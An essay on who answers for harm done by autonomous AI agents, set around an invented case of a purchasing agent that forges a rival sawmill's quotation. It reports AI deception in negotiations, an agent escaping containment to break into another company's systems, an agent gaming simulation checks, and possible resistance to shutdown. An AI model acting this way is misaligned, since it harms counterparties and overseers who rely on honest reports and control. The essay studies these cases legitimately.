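# Should responsibility for AI depend on the system's mind or on its autonomy?

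## What a responsibility regime has to decide

Legal responsibility for artificial intelligence is the area of law that determines who answers for harm caused by an AI system. Courts mostly adapt rules that are older than computers, on contract, negligence, fraud and defective products. This has become harder with AI agents, which can cause harm that nobody ordered. These programs pursue a task over many steps by sending email, browsing the web and using other software, often with little human oversight. A *responsibility regime* is a set of legal or institutional rules that determines who answers for a harm, on what grounds and with what sanction.

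Writers disagree about what those rules should depend on. Some would base them on features of a mind, such as emotion, self-interest or theory of mind, which is the ability to represent what others believe, want and feel, and to use that in acting. Others would base them instead on autonomy, meaning how far a system chooses its steps or goals without a person directing or approving them, and on controllability, meaning how reliably identified people can predict, limit, correct or stop it.

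Both camps argue against the same legal background, in which only people and legal entities such as companies answer for harm done by AI. No legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues note in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), so an AI system can neither owe a legal duty nor incur liability. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, draws the practical consequence in *AI and the Law* (2025): nobody can sue or prosecute the system, so a court has to find a person, human or corporate, who can answer for it. American judges proceed in the same way. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a self-driving car, the court treated the car as an object and weighed the conduct of the driver and the company, according to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*

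### The forged quotation

In an invented case, Pryce Joinery, a firm of twelve people that makes staircases, buys £250,000 of oak a year from Garside Timber. Pryce subscribes to a purchasing agent that a software company called Ostler develops and sells. Dawn Hatch, the employee who does Pryce's buying, instructs the agent to cut timber costs. The agent asks Garside for a discount, and Garside refuses twice. The agent then creates a fake quotation on a rival sawmill's letterhead, offering the same oak for 16 per cent less, and emails it to Garside. Garside matches the price for the year and loses £40,000.

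Nobody asked for the forgery or foresaw it. Hatch wanted lower prices and gave no thought to how the agent would get them. Pryce had set the agent up to send email without anyone approving each message. Ostler had tested the agent before selling it and had never seen it forge a document. Ostler's servers keep a log of everything the agent wrote and sent.

An AI model has done something similar to this forgery. In a simulated business test by Andon Labs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes while bargaining with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

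### Who answers, and what makes them answer

A regime has to settle two things about Garside's £40,000. It must pick an *addressee*, the person, company or other entity that has to answer. The candidates under present law are Hatch, Pryce and Ostler, and the agent itself would join them only if legislators changed the law. Real supply chains are longer. The Law Commission's list also includes data suppliers, companies that build someone else's model into a product, and resellers, and it leaves open that several of them are liable at once. The regime must also pick a *trigger*, the fact that must be true before the addressee has to answer. It usually needs a way to grade how severe the consequence should be.

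Arguments about minds mostly concern the addressee. Philosophers who deny that AI systems are moral agents argue that the systems feel nothing, are not conscious, do not understand what they are doing, or cannot act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues collect these arguments but base their own denial on a different one, that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, reduces the legal version to a syllogism in which an entity without certain characteristics cannot be legally responsible, AI systems lack those characteristics, and so they cannot be legally responsible. Waltermann rejects the first premise because people make the law and can attach responsibility to whatever they choose. That seems correct about what legislators can do, but it leaves open whether doing it would be wise.

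The syllogism relies on an *inner-capacity criterion*, a rule that an agent can be accountable only if it has a mental capacity such as emotion, self-interest or theory of mind. Such a rule helps decide whether an agent can be accountable, but not how to divide £40,000 between Pryce and Ostler.

Autonomy mostly matters at the other point, in setting the trigger and the grade. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, barristers and academics, published a non-binding account of English law, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It says it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer is liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. In a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it adds that much depends on the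 level of autonomy and on how much supervision people exercised or should have exercised. Here the agent's independence bears on what Pryce and Ostler owe, while the question of whether it has a mind does not come up.

A regime can therefore use both criteria. A legislature could refuse to hold the agent itself responsible because it has no feelings, and still let Pryce's liability rise with the agent's independence. Problems arise when the criterion for one question is used to settle the other. If independence alone were enough to make the agent answer in its own name, critics could object that there is nobody there to hold to account. If a future agent did pass the test for a mind, Pryce could call it the wrongdoer and itself a mere customer, just when the agent's independence would otherwise have counted most heavily against the firm. Waltermann replies that the law can hold the system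 and the people behind it responsible together. A statute could be drafted that way, but it would still need a rule for dividing the loss.

### Three kinds of fact

The forgery case involves three kinds of disputed fact. *Felt inner states* are facts about experience, such as whether the agent wanted anything or whether deceiving Garside felt like something to it. *Functional intent* is intent that observers ascribe to a system because its conduct is organised around a goal, without claiming that it experiences anything. Observers could ascribe it here because the forgery came after two refusals and served the goal of a lower price. Facts about *autonomy and control* concern what the agent could do and who oversaw it. It could email suppliers unsupervised, Hatch was not reading the messages, and Pryce could have required approval for each one.

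Ostler's log is good evidence of the second and third kinds and very thin evidence of the first. Theory of mind is hard to place in this scheme. A forged quotation works only by giving the supplier a false belief about a rival, so the agent acts like something that represents what Garside believes. Whether any experience accompanies this is a separate question, and people who list theory of mind beside emotion tend to conflate the two.

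### Explaining, paying and being punished

"Accountable" can also mean several things. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that to call someone responsible is either to expect her to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or to regard resentment, censure or praise as fitting. The law adds compensation and punishment, which lawyers treat separately. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) accept that compensation through civil claims and compulsory insurance may be the more pressing problem with robots, but they expect serious accidents to lead to criminal investigations too.

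Each sense of responsibility requires something different. Explaining requires memory or records. Hatch can explain her instruction, but only the log records how the quotation came about. Paying requires money, which Pryce, Ostler or an insurer has and the agent does not, and the payer need not deserve blame. Punishment involves condemnation, and the case for requiring a mind is strongest there. An argument that an agent cannot be accountable because it cannot suffer may therefore succeed for punishment and still have no bearing on who reimburses Garside.

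### The guilty mind

Most serious crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty mental state. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US state legislatures, reduces the many older terms for it to four levels of culpability.

| Level | Test | What would have put Hatch there |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Acting that way, or causing that result, is the person's conscious object | She told the agent to invent a rival offer |
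| Knowingly | The person is aware of what the conduct is, or is practically certain of its result | She read the quotation, knew it was false and let it go out |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She had caught the agent inventing prices before and left it running |
| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | She never considered the risk, though any reasonable buyer would have |

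The last two levels, recklessness and negligence, also require a gross lapse, meaning conduct far below that of a law-abiding or reasonable person. The first three levels depend on what the person actually had in mind, and Hatch reaches none of them on the facts of the case. Negligence is arguable, but it is rarely enough for a crime, because the Code requires at least recklessness where a statute names no mental state. Where the grade of an offence depends on the mental state, a court must use the lowest level that the prosecution has proved for any element.

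Criminal law already uses mental states to decide whether a defendant is liable and how serious the offence is, but those mental states belong to the human or corporate defendant. The Law Commission says explicitly that the test is whether the relevant person had the knowledge, whatever the system "knew". In its example, which is close to the forgery, a company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, the system learns that false statements sell better, and nobody checks what it sends. The offence of misleading investors requires knowledge or recklessness, and a company's state of mind generally comes from a human within it. Here, no human knew.

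A civil claim for deceit faces the same difficulty. According to the Taskforce's statement, as reported in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the claimant must show that the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. Garside cannot show that any developer or user had this state of mind.

### Liability without fault

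Two older legal devices can assign liability when the mental state is missing. One is *strict liability*, which is liability for harm without proof of fault. Owners of animals often bear it, as do manufacturers of defective products. Criminal lawyers distrust it, and the Model Penal Code largely confines it to violations, the Code's most minor class of offence. In English law, manufacturers' strict liability would not cover Garside, who lost money to a piece of software. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, and it applies to AI only where the AI is built into a physical product, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026).

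*Vicarious liability* makes one party, typically an employer, liable for another's wrong. If Hatch had forged the quotation herself while doing the firm's buying, Pryce would probably have been liable, however honest its owners. But Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability requires a wrong by another legal person, and the agent is not one. Pryce could still be vicariously liable for Hatch if she had used the agent carelessly. There is an exception for duties that a party cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital that fails in such a duty through an AI system is likely to be liable even if it adopted the system carefully. A timber merchant negotiating a price has no such protection.

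So a firm may be responsible for a lie that an employee tells for a commercial reason, but not for the same lie told by software for the same reason.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* for a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of fault, because a machine chose the act. Matthias argues that people are responsible only if they have control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, the maker transfers control to the user through the operating manual. A user who burns the house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. This arrangement fails for machines that learn, because they change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to a building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half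 an hour, at great cost. Neither the maker nor the building's owner could have predicted it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Pryce's agent fits Matthias's argument even if it learned nothing after delivery, since neither Hatch nor Ostler could have predicted that a request for savings would end in forgery. But a lack of control does not rule out legal liability. Though Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of the paper, under strict liability a dog's owner can owe damages for a bite that nobody could fairly blame on the owner. Legislators could likewise make someone pay for harm done by an AI system, but that would not make anyone morally responsible for it.

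English lawyers also doubt how wide the gap is. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that the gap was more theoretical than real because somebody has decided to use the AI. He and Matthias consider control at different moments. Matthias considers the moment the system acts, when more autonomy means less human control and so less responsibility. The Taskforce considers the decisions to build, release and supervise the system, which people still control, and more autonomy makes liability for those decisions more likely. Lavy did concede that a gap remains when a reasonable deployment causes harm.

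The Law Commission's discussion of foreseeability narrows the gap further. Even a very small risk can count as foreseeable in negligence, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. Ostler's clean test record therefore does not settle whether the harm was foreseeable, especially after Andon Labs published an example of a leading model inventing quotes. But a defendant who took every reasonable precaution is not negligent, however foreseeable the harm. The Commission adds that it may be acceptable for no one to be liable in such cases, since no one is liable for plenty of the harm humans cause each other either.

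Garside's most promising claim is probably that Pryce made a careless misstatement. Freshfields reports that liability is more likely where a firm presents an AI system as communicating on its behalf, and Pryce let the agent write to suppliers in its name. No English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf. If a court attributed the email to Pryce and found its supervision of the agent careless, Pryce would have to pay even though nobody there meant to lie. If the court found that Pryce and Ostler had both taken reasonable care, Garside would not recover the £40,000.

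## The case for requiring emotion, self-interest and theory of mind

If Pryce and Ostler both took reasonable care, the agent is the only party left that did anything wrong, and Garside might well ask why it cannot hold the agent to account. According to *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025), most people who have considered the matter think that machines cannot be moral agents and that responsibility must always rest with a human. They agree much more on that conclusion than on the reasons for it.

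Emotion, self-interest and theory of mind are separate requirements, though they are often listed together as things machines lack. Each goes with a different view of the purpose of holding someone responsible. Emotion matters most if a wrongdoer has to deserve punishment. Self-interest matters if sanctions are meant to deter. Theory of mind matters if blame is meant to communicate something, because whoever is blamed has to be able to understand it.

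### Véliz's moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use the word *zombie* for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves exactly like one, but has no experience. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies the idea to ethics. A moral zombie gives to charity, protects the weak, and insults and betrays people, all without feeling empathy, guilt or shame. Véliz accepts that such a creature could do good and harm, as hurricanes do harm, but denies that it could be a moral agent. She treats algorithms, robots and AI as more or less the same thing, and considers them partial zombies because they duplicate only some human functions.

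Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A moral agent is someone who is responsible for what she does, so that praise and blame are appropriate.
2. Nobody is responsible in this way unless she can recognise other people's moral claims and act on them as reasons.
3. Acting on a moral reason requires caring about it, and a being that has never felt pleasure or pain cannot care about anything or understand what it means to hurt someone.
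4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which Véliz takes from Hume. He held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without some feeling. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave, because pain has never meant anything to it. Véliz does not require first-hand experience of every kind of suffering. Someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour because they have felt other kinds of pain.

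Véliz also says that algorithms are not autonomous, but she uses the word differently from engineers. Pryce's agent chose its own steps without help and forged a quotation without anyone's prompting, but Véliz gives this kind of independence little weight because a tornado has it too. Of the eight senses of "autonomy" that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished, Véliz finds two that bear on moral agency: governing oneself by one's own values and responding to reasons. On her account both depend on feeling, so a system could become more and more autonomous in the engineer's sense without ever becoming autonomous in hers. Some of the apparent disagreement between people who look at minds and people who look at autonomy comes from these two uses of the word.

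Some of Véliz's supporting claims are now dated. For example, she wrote in 2021 that we can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. People now redirect AI agents all the time by explaining, in ordinary sentences, why they should do something else. Véliz could reply that the explanation is just another input, and that nothing in it matters to the agent. That reply is fair, but it depends entirely on her third and fourth premises. On the fourth, she concedes that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel.

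The main dispute is with functionalists about morality, who think that behaving like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. The first of Véliz's two answers to them is that a machine will only ever pursue proxies for what matters. A programmer who wants a machine to spare people suffering might tell it never to make anyone cry, then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and the rule would still fail in some case nobody thought of. This objection is stronger against lists of rules than against systems that learn from examples, though the forgery illustrates the worry fairly well, since lower costs were a proxy for what Hatch wanted and the instruction left out honesty.

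Her other answer, which she considers more important, is that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people behind them escape responsibility and so encourage recklessness. "Punishing robots would be mere staging," she writes, since locking up something that does not value freedom takes nothing away from it. The risk of recklessness is a good reason not to blame machines, but it concerns the consequences of blaming them and would hold even if the third premise were false.

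Evidence from neuroscience seems to support that premise in humans, but Pryce's agent had no trouble choosing. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, recounts the case of Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After a brain tumour and surgery, Elliot was emotionally numb and could no longer make trivial choices, such as when to see a doctor. His case suggests that emotion is part of how people choose.

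Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant start from the relationship between the two sides instead of from what happens inside one of them. They coined the term "vulnerability gap", which the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap* describes as a critical imbalance in dealings between people and AI systems. They think AI is distinctive because only the people in these dealings are vulnerable. In their view, the fact that nobody fully understands or controls machines does not set them apart, because people often have poor insight into their own conduct and poor control over it. Had Hatch forged the quotation, she would have risked her job and her name in the timber trade, and perhaps had to face Garside's sales manager. The agent can cost Garside £40,000, and Garside can do nothing to the agent that matters to it. This argument rests on a weaker claim than Véliz's that only a being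 that has suffered can understand suffering. It also suggests a remedy, which is to make sure that somebody on the other side of the deal has something at stake.

### Psychopaths in court

Psychopaths are a natural test of how far responsibility depends on emotion. They can reason well about how to get what they want, but they feel little guilt, remorse or compassion. Nerantzi concentrates on the "subclinical" kind, who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive, and who often do well in white-collar jobs. In one study she cites, researchers asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, and some answered, "It's not socially acceptable." They knew there was a rule but seemed to regard it as a matter of etiquette.

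Courts convict people who feel no remorse. The insanity defence protects defendants with disordered thinking, such as delusions, but does not excuse someone merely for lacking remorse. If criminal responsibility required moral emotion, courts would have to acquit people who lack it.

Some philosophers and criminal lawyers think the courts are wrong. They argue that a psychopath can only parrot moral language, that it is unfair to impose the burden of blame on someone who cannot respond to moral reasons, and that the insanity defence should widen to cover emotional impairments. Their opponents, who consider psychopaths "bad, not mad", draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. They reply that a man who cannot see why injuring someone counts against an action is still judging that it doesn't, and that others can blame him for that judgment.

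Nerantzi does not take a side, but she argues that people should be consistent. Anyone who denies that AI systems can be responsible on the grounds that they lack moral emotion also has a reason to excuse psychopaths. That seems right, and few legislatures would probably agree to excuse them. So courts do not currently require moral emotion for criminal responsibility. This does not show that AI systems are responsible, since psychopaths are conscious and can suffer. Nerantzi claims only that the comparison removes one obstacle.

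Véliz agrees that psychopaths are not full moral agents, and she notes some evidence that they are less sensitive to pain than other people, which might help explain their indifference to others' pain. But she claims only that sentience is necessary, not that it is sufficient, so she is logically correct that a sentient psychopath is no counterexample. Courts do not convict small children, who feel pain, so sentience is clearly not sufficient. Criminal practice does not show that it is necessary, because every human defendant has been able to feel something, and no court has had to decide whether one who could not would be guilty.

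Whatever else he lacks, a psychopath does usually care about his money and his freedom. Punishing him is more than staging for that reason.

### Sanctions and self-interest

Bryson (2018), summarising work with two law professors in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, says that no safeguards would keep "synthetic persons" legally accountable. She thinks the law's main purpose is to dissuade people from wrongdoing by telling them the penalties in advance and then imposing them. Her example is the elderly woman who won an enormous award from McDonald's after its coffee burned her. Bryson says the woman did not need that much money, but a smaller sum would not have persuaded the company to serve its coffee cooler.

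From this Bryson derives two conditions for any legal person. It must be able to know the law and carry it out on its own behalf, and the law's penalties must dissuade it. AI fails the second. Fines and prison work on human beings because we share with other social species a deep aversion to isolation and to losing power. Even a guppy will die of stress if isolated. Bryson doubts that anyone could programme an aversion like that. Suppose a robot contained a bomb set to explode once it had been alone for five minutes. The bomb would do the robot far more damage than ten minutes of loneliness does a person, but it need not motivate the robot at all. She asks which part of a phone would know or care if someone put the same device in it.

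The example depends on machines being assemblies of separate parts, which is less true of today's AI agents. The same trained network processes the text it is given and picks the next action, so a written threat can at least affect the choice.

A later version of the argument does not have this weakness. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, set aside consciousness and pain, for which there are no agreed measures, and say that the law needs "a guaranteed responsiveness to penalty". The guarantee matters because engineers can easily design an AI system to respond to incentives, but they, the system's operator or a capable attacker can just as easily switch the response off. Human aversions to losing liberty or status are permanent and affect the whole person. If a court could fine Pryce's agent and the agent had learned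 to avoid fines, Ostler could ship an update the next morning that removed the avoidance, and the court would lose its leverage.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion from the law and economics of delegation, which is the study of how people keep those who act for them honest. The usual methods are performance pay, dismissal, court-imposed fines or prison, and damage to reputation. Most of these assume an agent that cares about money, freedom or standing, and AI agents do not care about them by default. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. The trouble with human agents is disloyalty, whereas an AI agent often does harm because it is not up to an unfamiliar task, as when a customer-service agent misstates company policy. The forgery does not fit this second point well, because the agent was good at what it was doing and more competence would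 probably have produced a better forgery.

Deterrence needs a goal that the penalty can obstruct, but it may not need any feeling about the obstruction. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article on how to identify AI agents and assign liability to them, discusses the objection that penalties work by frustrating desires, causing fear and inflicting pain, and that AI agents have no desires and feel no fear or pain. The article's reply is that an agent is something that behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular state of affairs, and that words like "want" need mean no more than this. The reply seems sound. If an agent needs money in an account to keep buying timber, a fine that empties the account obstructs its goal, and an agent that plans ahead has a reason to avoid the fine. Experiments are needed to find out whether threatened sanctions change what current systems do.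 Even a good result would show only that a system responds today, and Schmitz and Bryson worry that it may not respond after the next update.

### Retraining instead of punishing

A more impatient reply is that nobody needs to punish a machine because there are better ways to change it. Andy Masley's *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* responds to a popular image, apparently from an old IBM presentation, about computers never being accountable. He points out that no employer would kill a slow worker and replace him with one half a second faster, or perform neurosurgery on a driver who had run over a squirrel, but companies routinely do the equivalent to software. He argues that social punishment is only a clumsy means to better behaviour. In his view, rewiring works better, and although it would be deeply evil to do this to people, doing it to computers harms nobody. Masley guesses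 that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymo's driverless cars do over the same distance.

This is persuasive as an account of prevention. Ostler could retrain the purchasing agent, block it from creating documents on other firms' letterheads, or withdraw it, and each would probably do more to prevent the next forgery than a fine would do to reform a human buyer. It also means that conduct can be changed without suffering, and changing conduct is a large part of what people want from accountability.

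However, an agent does not retrain itself after doing wrong. Ostler has to decide to retrain it, at some expense, and will decide faster if it stands to lose money otherwise. So Masley's remedy depends on somebody who responds to sanctions, which Bryson would say was her point. She also wants companies to document how they build and train their systems and to log what the systems decide, so that courts have evidence against the people in charge. Her position and Masley's are closer than they sound, since both would alter the machine and Masley welcomes the pressure that complaints and bad publicity put on the company behind it. They differ over whether altering the machine counts as accountability. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that it does, with modification, disconnection and deletion as forms of censure for artificial agents. Schmitz and Bryson reply that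 this is like calling fly-swatting an attribution of responsibility.

The other difficulty is timing. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) compares a scientist and an AI agent who are each trying to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. Either could make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping an inconvenient diagnostic, and either might foresee that this would hide a real error. The scientist also knows that she may personally face consequences for the shortcut, and this affects her choice before she makes it. The agent can predict the result but has no future of its own at stake, and engineers correct it after it has acted.

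DeBardeleben's real case is from July 2026, when an agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben thinks that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place, because the model kept to its assigned objective throughout and the consequences fell on the people and institutions around it.

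### Building in something to lose

If sanctions fail because the agent has nothing to lose, one suggestion is that developers could train it to value its own money or its own continued operation. Punishment could then take away something it values.

Kolt thinks that this could backfire. In the forgery case, a purchasing agent with a bank balance that it tried to protect would have a reason to accept a kickback from a sawmill. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that such programming would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. An agent that valued its freedom would also have a reason to resist shutdown, one of the main ways to stop an agent that misbehaves. DeBardeleben adds that it might hide its defects to keep its authority. Garside would be worse off with a system that hid its mistakes from Ostler than with one that did not mind being fined.

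People also hide evidence and run from the police, and nobody concludes that they should have less to lose. Schmitz and Bryson think enforcement usually works on people because they are roughly equal in power and share similar motives. Digital systems, by contrast, can change and multiply almost instantly. Bryson also has a moral objection. Even if someone could build a machine that suffers, she asks what right they would have to build one that people would buy and sell.

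These are strong reasons not to build self-preservation into AI systems just to make them punishable. They don't settle what to do if it emerges without being designed in, which Kolt notes some researchers think could happen. Threats might then have some effect on the system, but relying on them would mean bargaining with something that its owners already had trouble switching off. A sanction can deter the agent itself only if the agent has something to lose, but that is not enough. A toddler has plenty to lose but fails Bryson's other condition, because he cannot know the law and act on it.

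### Blame needs someone to hear it

In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) discuss criminal liability for self-driving cars. They focus on German law because they think that if it can accommodate guilty robots, any legal system can. Germany treats "no punishment without blameworthiness" as a constitutional principle, and in 1952 its Federal Court of Justice explained that the state may blame adults because they can choose right over wrong.

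Their argument starts from Locke's view that a person is accountable because she is conscious of her past acts as her own, and Kant's view that she knows through her conscience that she could have acted otherwise. They argue that a robot is not conscious of its freedom, has no sense of itself as something with a past and a future, and cannot grasp what a right or an obligation is. It therefore cannot conceive of itself as morally responsible, and there is no point in reproaching it. Punishing it would not work either, because it could not connect the punishment with what it did before.

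Some German theorists have a less demanding theory, in which a conviction serves to restore public trust in a law that the offender has called into question. This theory does not depend on free will, but Gless and colleagues think it still does not support convicting robots. They argue that only someone who could take part in an argument about the rules can call a rule into question by breaking it. A small child who takes another child's toy does not challenge the law of theft. Adults may restrain her, but it makes little sense to convict her.

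Gless and colleagues discuss self-reflection and conscience but not theory of mind, which is also needed to understand blame. Suppose Garside's owner rings Pryce's owner and says, "You lied to us." The accusation implies that Garside was entitled to honest dealing, that Pryce disregarded this, and that Pryce owes an answer, whether an excuse, an apology or a cheque. To understand it, Pryce's owner has to see that Garside has a point of view and also a claim that counts whether or not it suits Pryce. A hearer who recognised only the point of view would learn only that a supplier was angry.

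Theory of mind in the usual sense covers the first part. Nerantzi reports that psychopaths tend to have normal cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and feel, but to lack affective empathy, the sharing of those feelings. Their skill at manipulation depends on cognitive empathy. The forgery, too, depended on predicting what Garside would believe. So theory of mind is certainly not sufficient for responsibility, and in the forgery it was part of the means of doing wrong. An agent may need theory of mind to understand blame, but it mainly needs a grasp of claims, and skill at predicting beliefs is no evidence of that.

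Philosophers disagree about how much whoever is blamed has to understand. In the tradition of P. F. Strawson, blaming people exposes them to resentment and indignation, which is fair only if they can feel the force of those reactions. Followers of Scanlon treat blame as a demand for justification, which anyone who can reason about their own conduct can meet. An AI agent comes much closer to meeting the second standard. Ostler could show the agent its log and ask why it invented a rival's offer, and it would produce an answer, perhaps with an apology. But as a commenter on Masley's post pointed out, an AI system might just generate a plausible story with no connection to its computation, whereas a person's account of an accident, even if partly reconstructed, is grounded in thinking that took place.

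Gless and colleagues limited their claims to the robots of 2016. They allowed that future machines might work with a system of merits and demerits, and that people could then "blame" a machine that recognised its own acts as undesirable. This standard is much lower than a Kantian conscience. Current language models arguably meet it already, since they can generate text that calls forging a quotation dishonest and explains whom it wrongs. Nobody knows how to tell whether they have a Kantian conscience. Gless and colleagues placed the ability to understand punishment at a still later stage, and that part of their case has held up better.

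### Who answers for the forgery

On any of these arguments, a court should not hold the purchasing agent responsible for the forged quotation, but Pryce could not avoid responsibility by blaming the agent either. When Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The case did not require deciding whether the chatbot had feelings. According to Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the airline lost because it was as responsible for what the chatbot told customers as for what was on its website.

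Writers who require a mind for responsibility rule out the agent, but they disagree about which people are responsible. Véliz holds people fully responsible for their tools, and she includes everyone who designed, programmed, commissioned, implemented or was supposed to supervise the system. That covers Ostler, Pryce and probably Hatch. Gless and colleagues are more lenient about criminal liability. They reject the excuse that the machine acted on its own, because its unpredictability makes care necessary. But they would convict operators only for neglecting reasonable measures, such as proper testing, monitoring and a quick response to complaints, and they would treat any harm that occurs despite those measures as a risk that society has accepted.

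Bryson proposes the most specific rule, which is that whoever chooses to let a system operate autonomously should pay the fine or go to jail when it breaks the law. In this case that is Pryce. Under her rule, Garside would get its money even if Pryce had been careful, whereas under English negligence law it would not. The rule is much harder to defend when the penalty is prison, because it would jail someone at Pryce for a lie that nobody there told or knew about. Bryson arrives at the rule by asking which beings a penalty can dissuade, but the rule itself makes liability depend on who allowed the system its autonomy.

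## The case for inferring intent from an AI system's conduct

Garside cannot prove deceit, because no person at Pryce or Ostler meant to lie. But if Hatch herself had been refused twice and then forged a rival's quotation, a court would not need a confession to conclude that she meant to deceive.

Some lawyers want to keep intent as a legal concept but infer it from conduct, without asking whether the system feels or wants anything. Gervais and Nay argue for this in *The Phantom Agent*. They reject both the view that a system without consciousness cannot act intentionally in any sense that matters to the law and the view that sophisticated systems should become legal subjects. They argue that judges infer intent, impute it and sometimes invent it, depending on the purpose it serves in a given area of law, and have never treated it as simply a report of someone's mental state.

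### What intent is for

Gervais and Nay think that intent serves three purposes. In contract law, it separates promises that courts will enforce from talk that they will not. Their example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which Zehmer agreed in writing to sell his farm and later claimed that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and behaviour had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious, and what he privately meant made no difference. American statutes on electronic commerce go further by recognising contracts that "electronic agents" form with no human watching. The necessary intent comes from the decision to use such a system for making deals.

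Criminal law uses intent to allocate blame. Juries cannot observe intent, so they infer it from the circumstances, and courts can find it in companies by imputing an employee's state of mind to the firm. In tort, the law of civil wrongs, courts use intent to identify conduct that deserves heavier consequences, such as broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages. A person can intend a harm in this sense without wanting it, if she knew with substantial certainty that it would follow.

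These examples show that legal intent is often something other than a private feeling, but they don't all show the same thing. Zehmer could not have escaped the contract by proving that he really was joking, because intent in contract law depends on appearance. A murder defendant can escape conviction by showing that he was sleepwalking, because the jury uses his conduct only as evidence of a state of mind. An AI agent's conduct is therefore enough under the contract law approach. Under the criminal law approach, somebody has to explain what that conduct is evidence of, and there may be no state of mind of the kind criminal law has in view behind the forged email. Gervais and Nay concede that criminal law is the harder problem, and they would not ascribe guilt to a machine at all.

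### Attribution without personhood

A court can decide *attribution* without deciding an AI system's *status*. Status is whether something is a legal person with rights and standing, while attribution is whose intent, reliance and responsibility the law will recognise in a particular dispute. For example, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, an American appeals court treated a recommendation algorithm's choice of video as the platform's own expressive conduct. The algorithm's behaviour mattered to the outcome, but TikTok had to answer for it.

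Gervais and Nay reject the worry that legally recognising a system's intent would in practice make it a legal person, because the law would attribute intent one doctrine at a time. A finding that helps to prove a design defect does not give the system the capacity to make contracts or the guilty mind needed for a crime, whereas a legal person gets the whole set of legal capacities at once. Attribution also leaves a human or a company responsible and gives the system no rights.

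To decide when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional, they propose five factors. The right-hand column below applies them to the forgery.

| Factor | Why it counts | In the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | A wide gap between instruction and conduct makes the conduct more than an extension of the instruction | Hatch asked for savings, and the agent came up with the forgery |
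| Goal persistence | Adapting to obstacles is a familiar sign of purpose | Two refusals, then a new approach |
| Inducement of reliance | A design that wins trust makes the reliance foreseeable | The agent wrote to a regular supplier in Pryce's name |
| Opacity | Proof of human intent may be unobtainable if nobody can reconstruct what happened | The log records each step but may not explain it |
| Deployment context | Finance, health care, education and contact with children justify a lower threshold | An ordinary sale between two businesses |

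Their main example of induced reliance is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a fourteen-year-old who took his own life after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. The court allowed claims about the chatbot's design to go ahead without treating its lack of consciousness as decisive.

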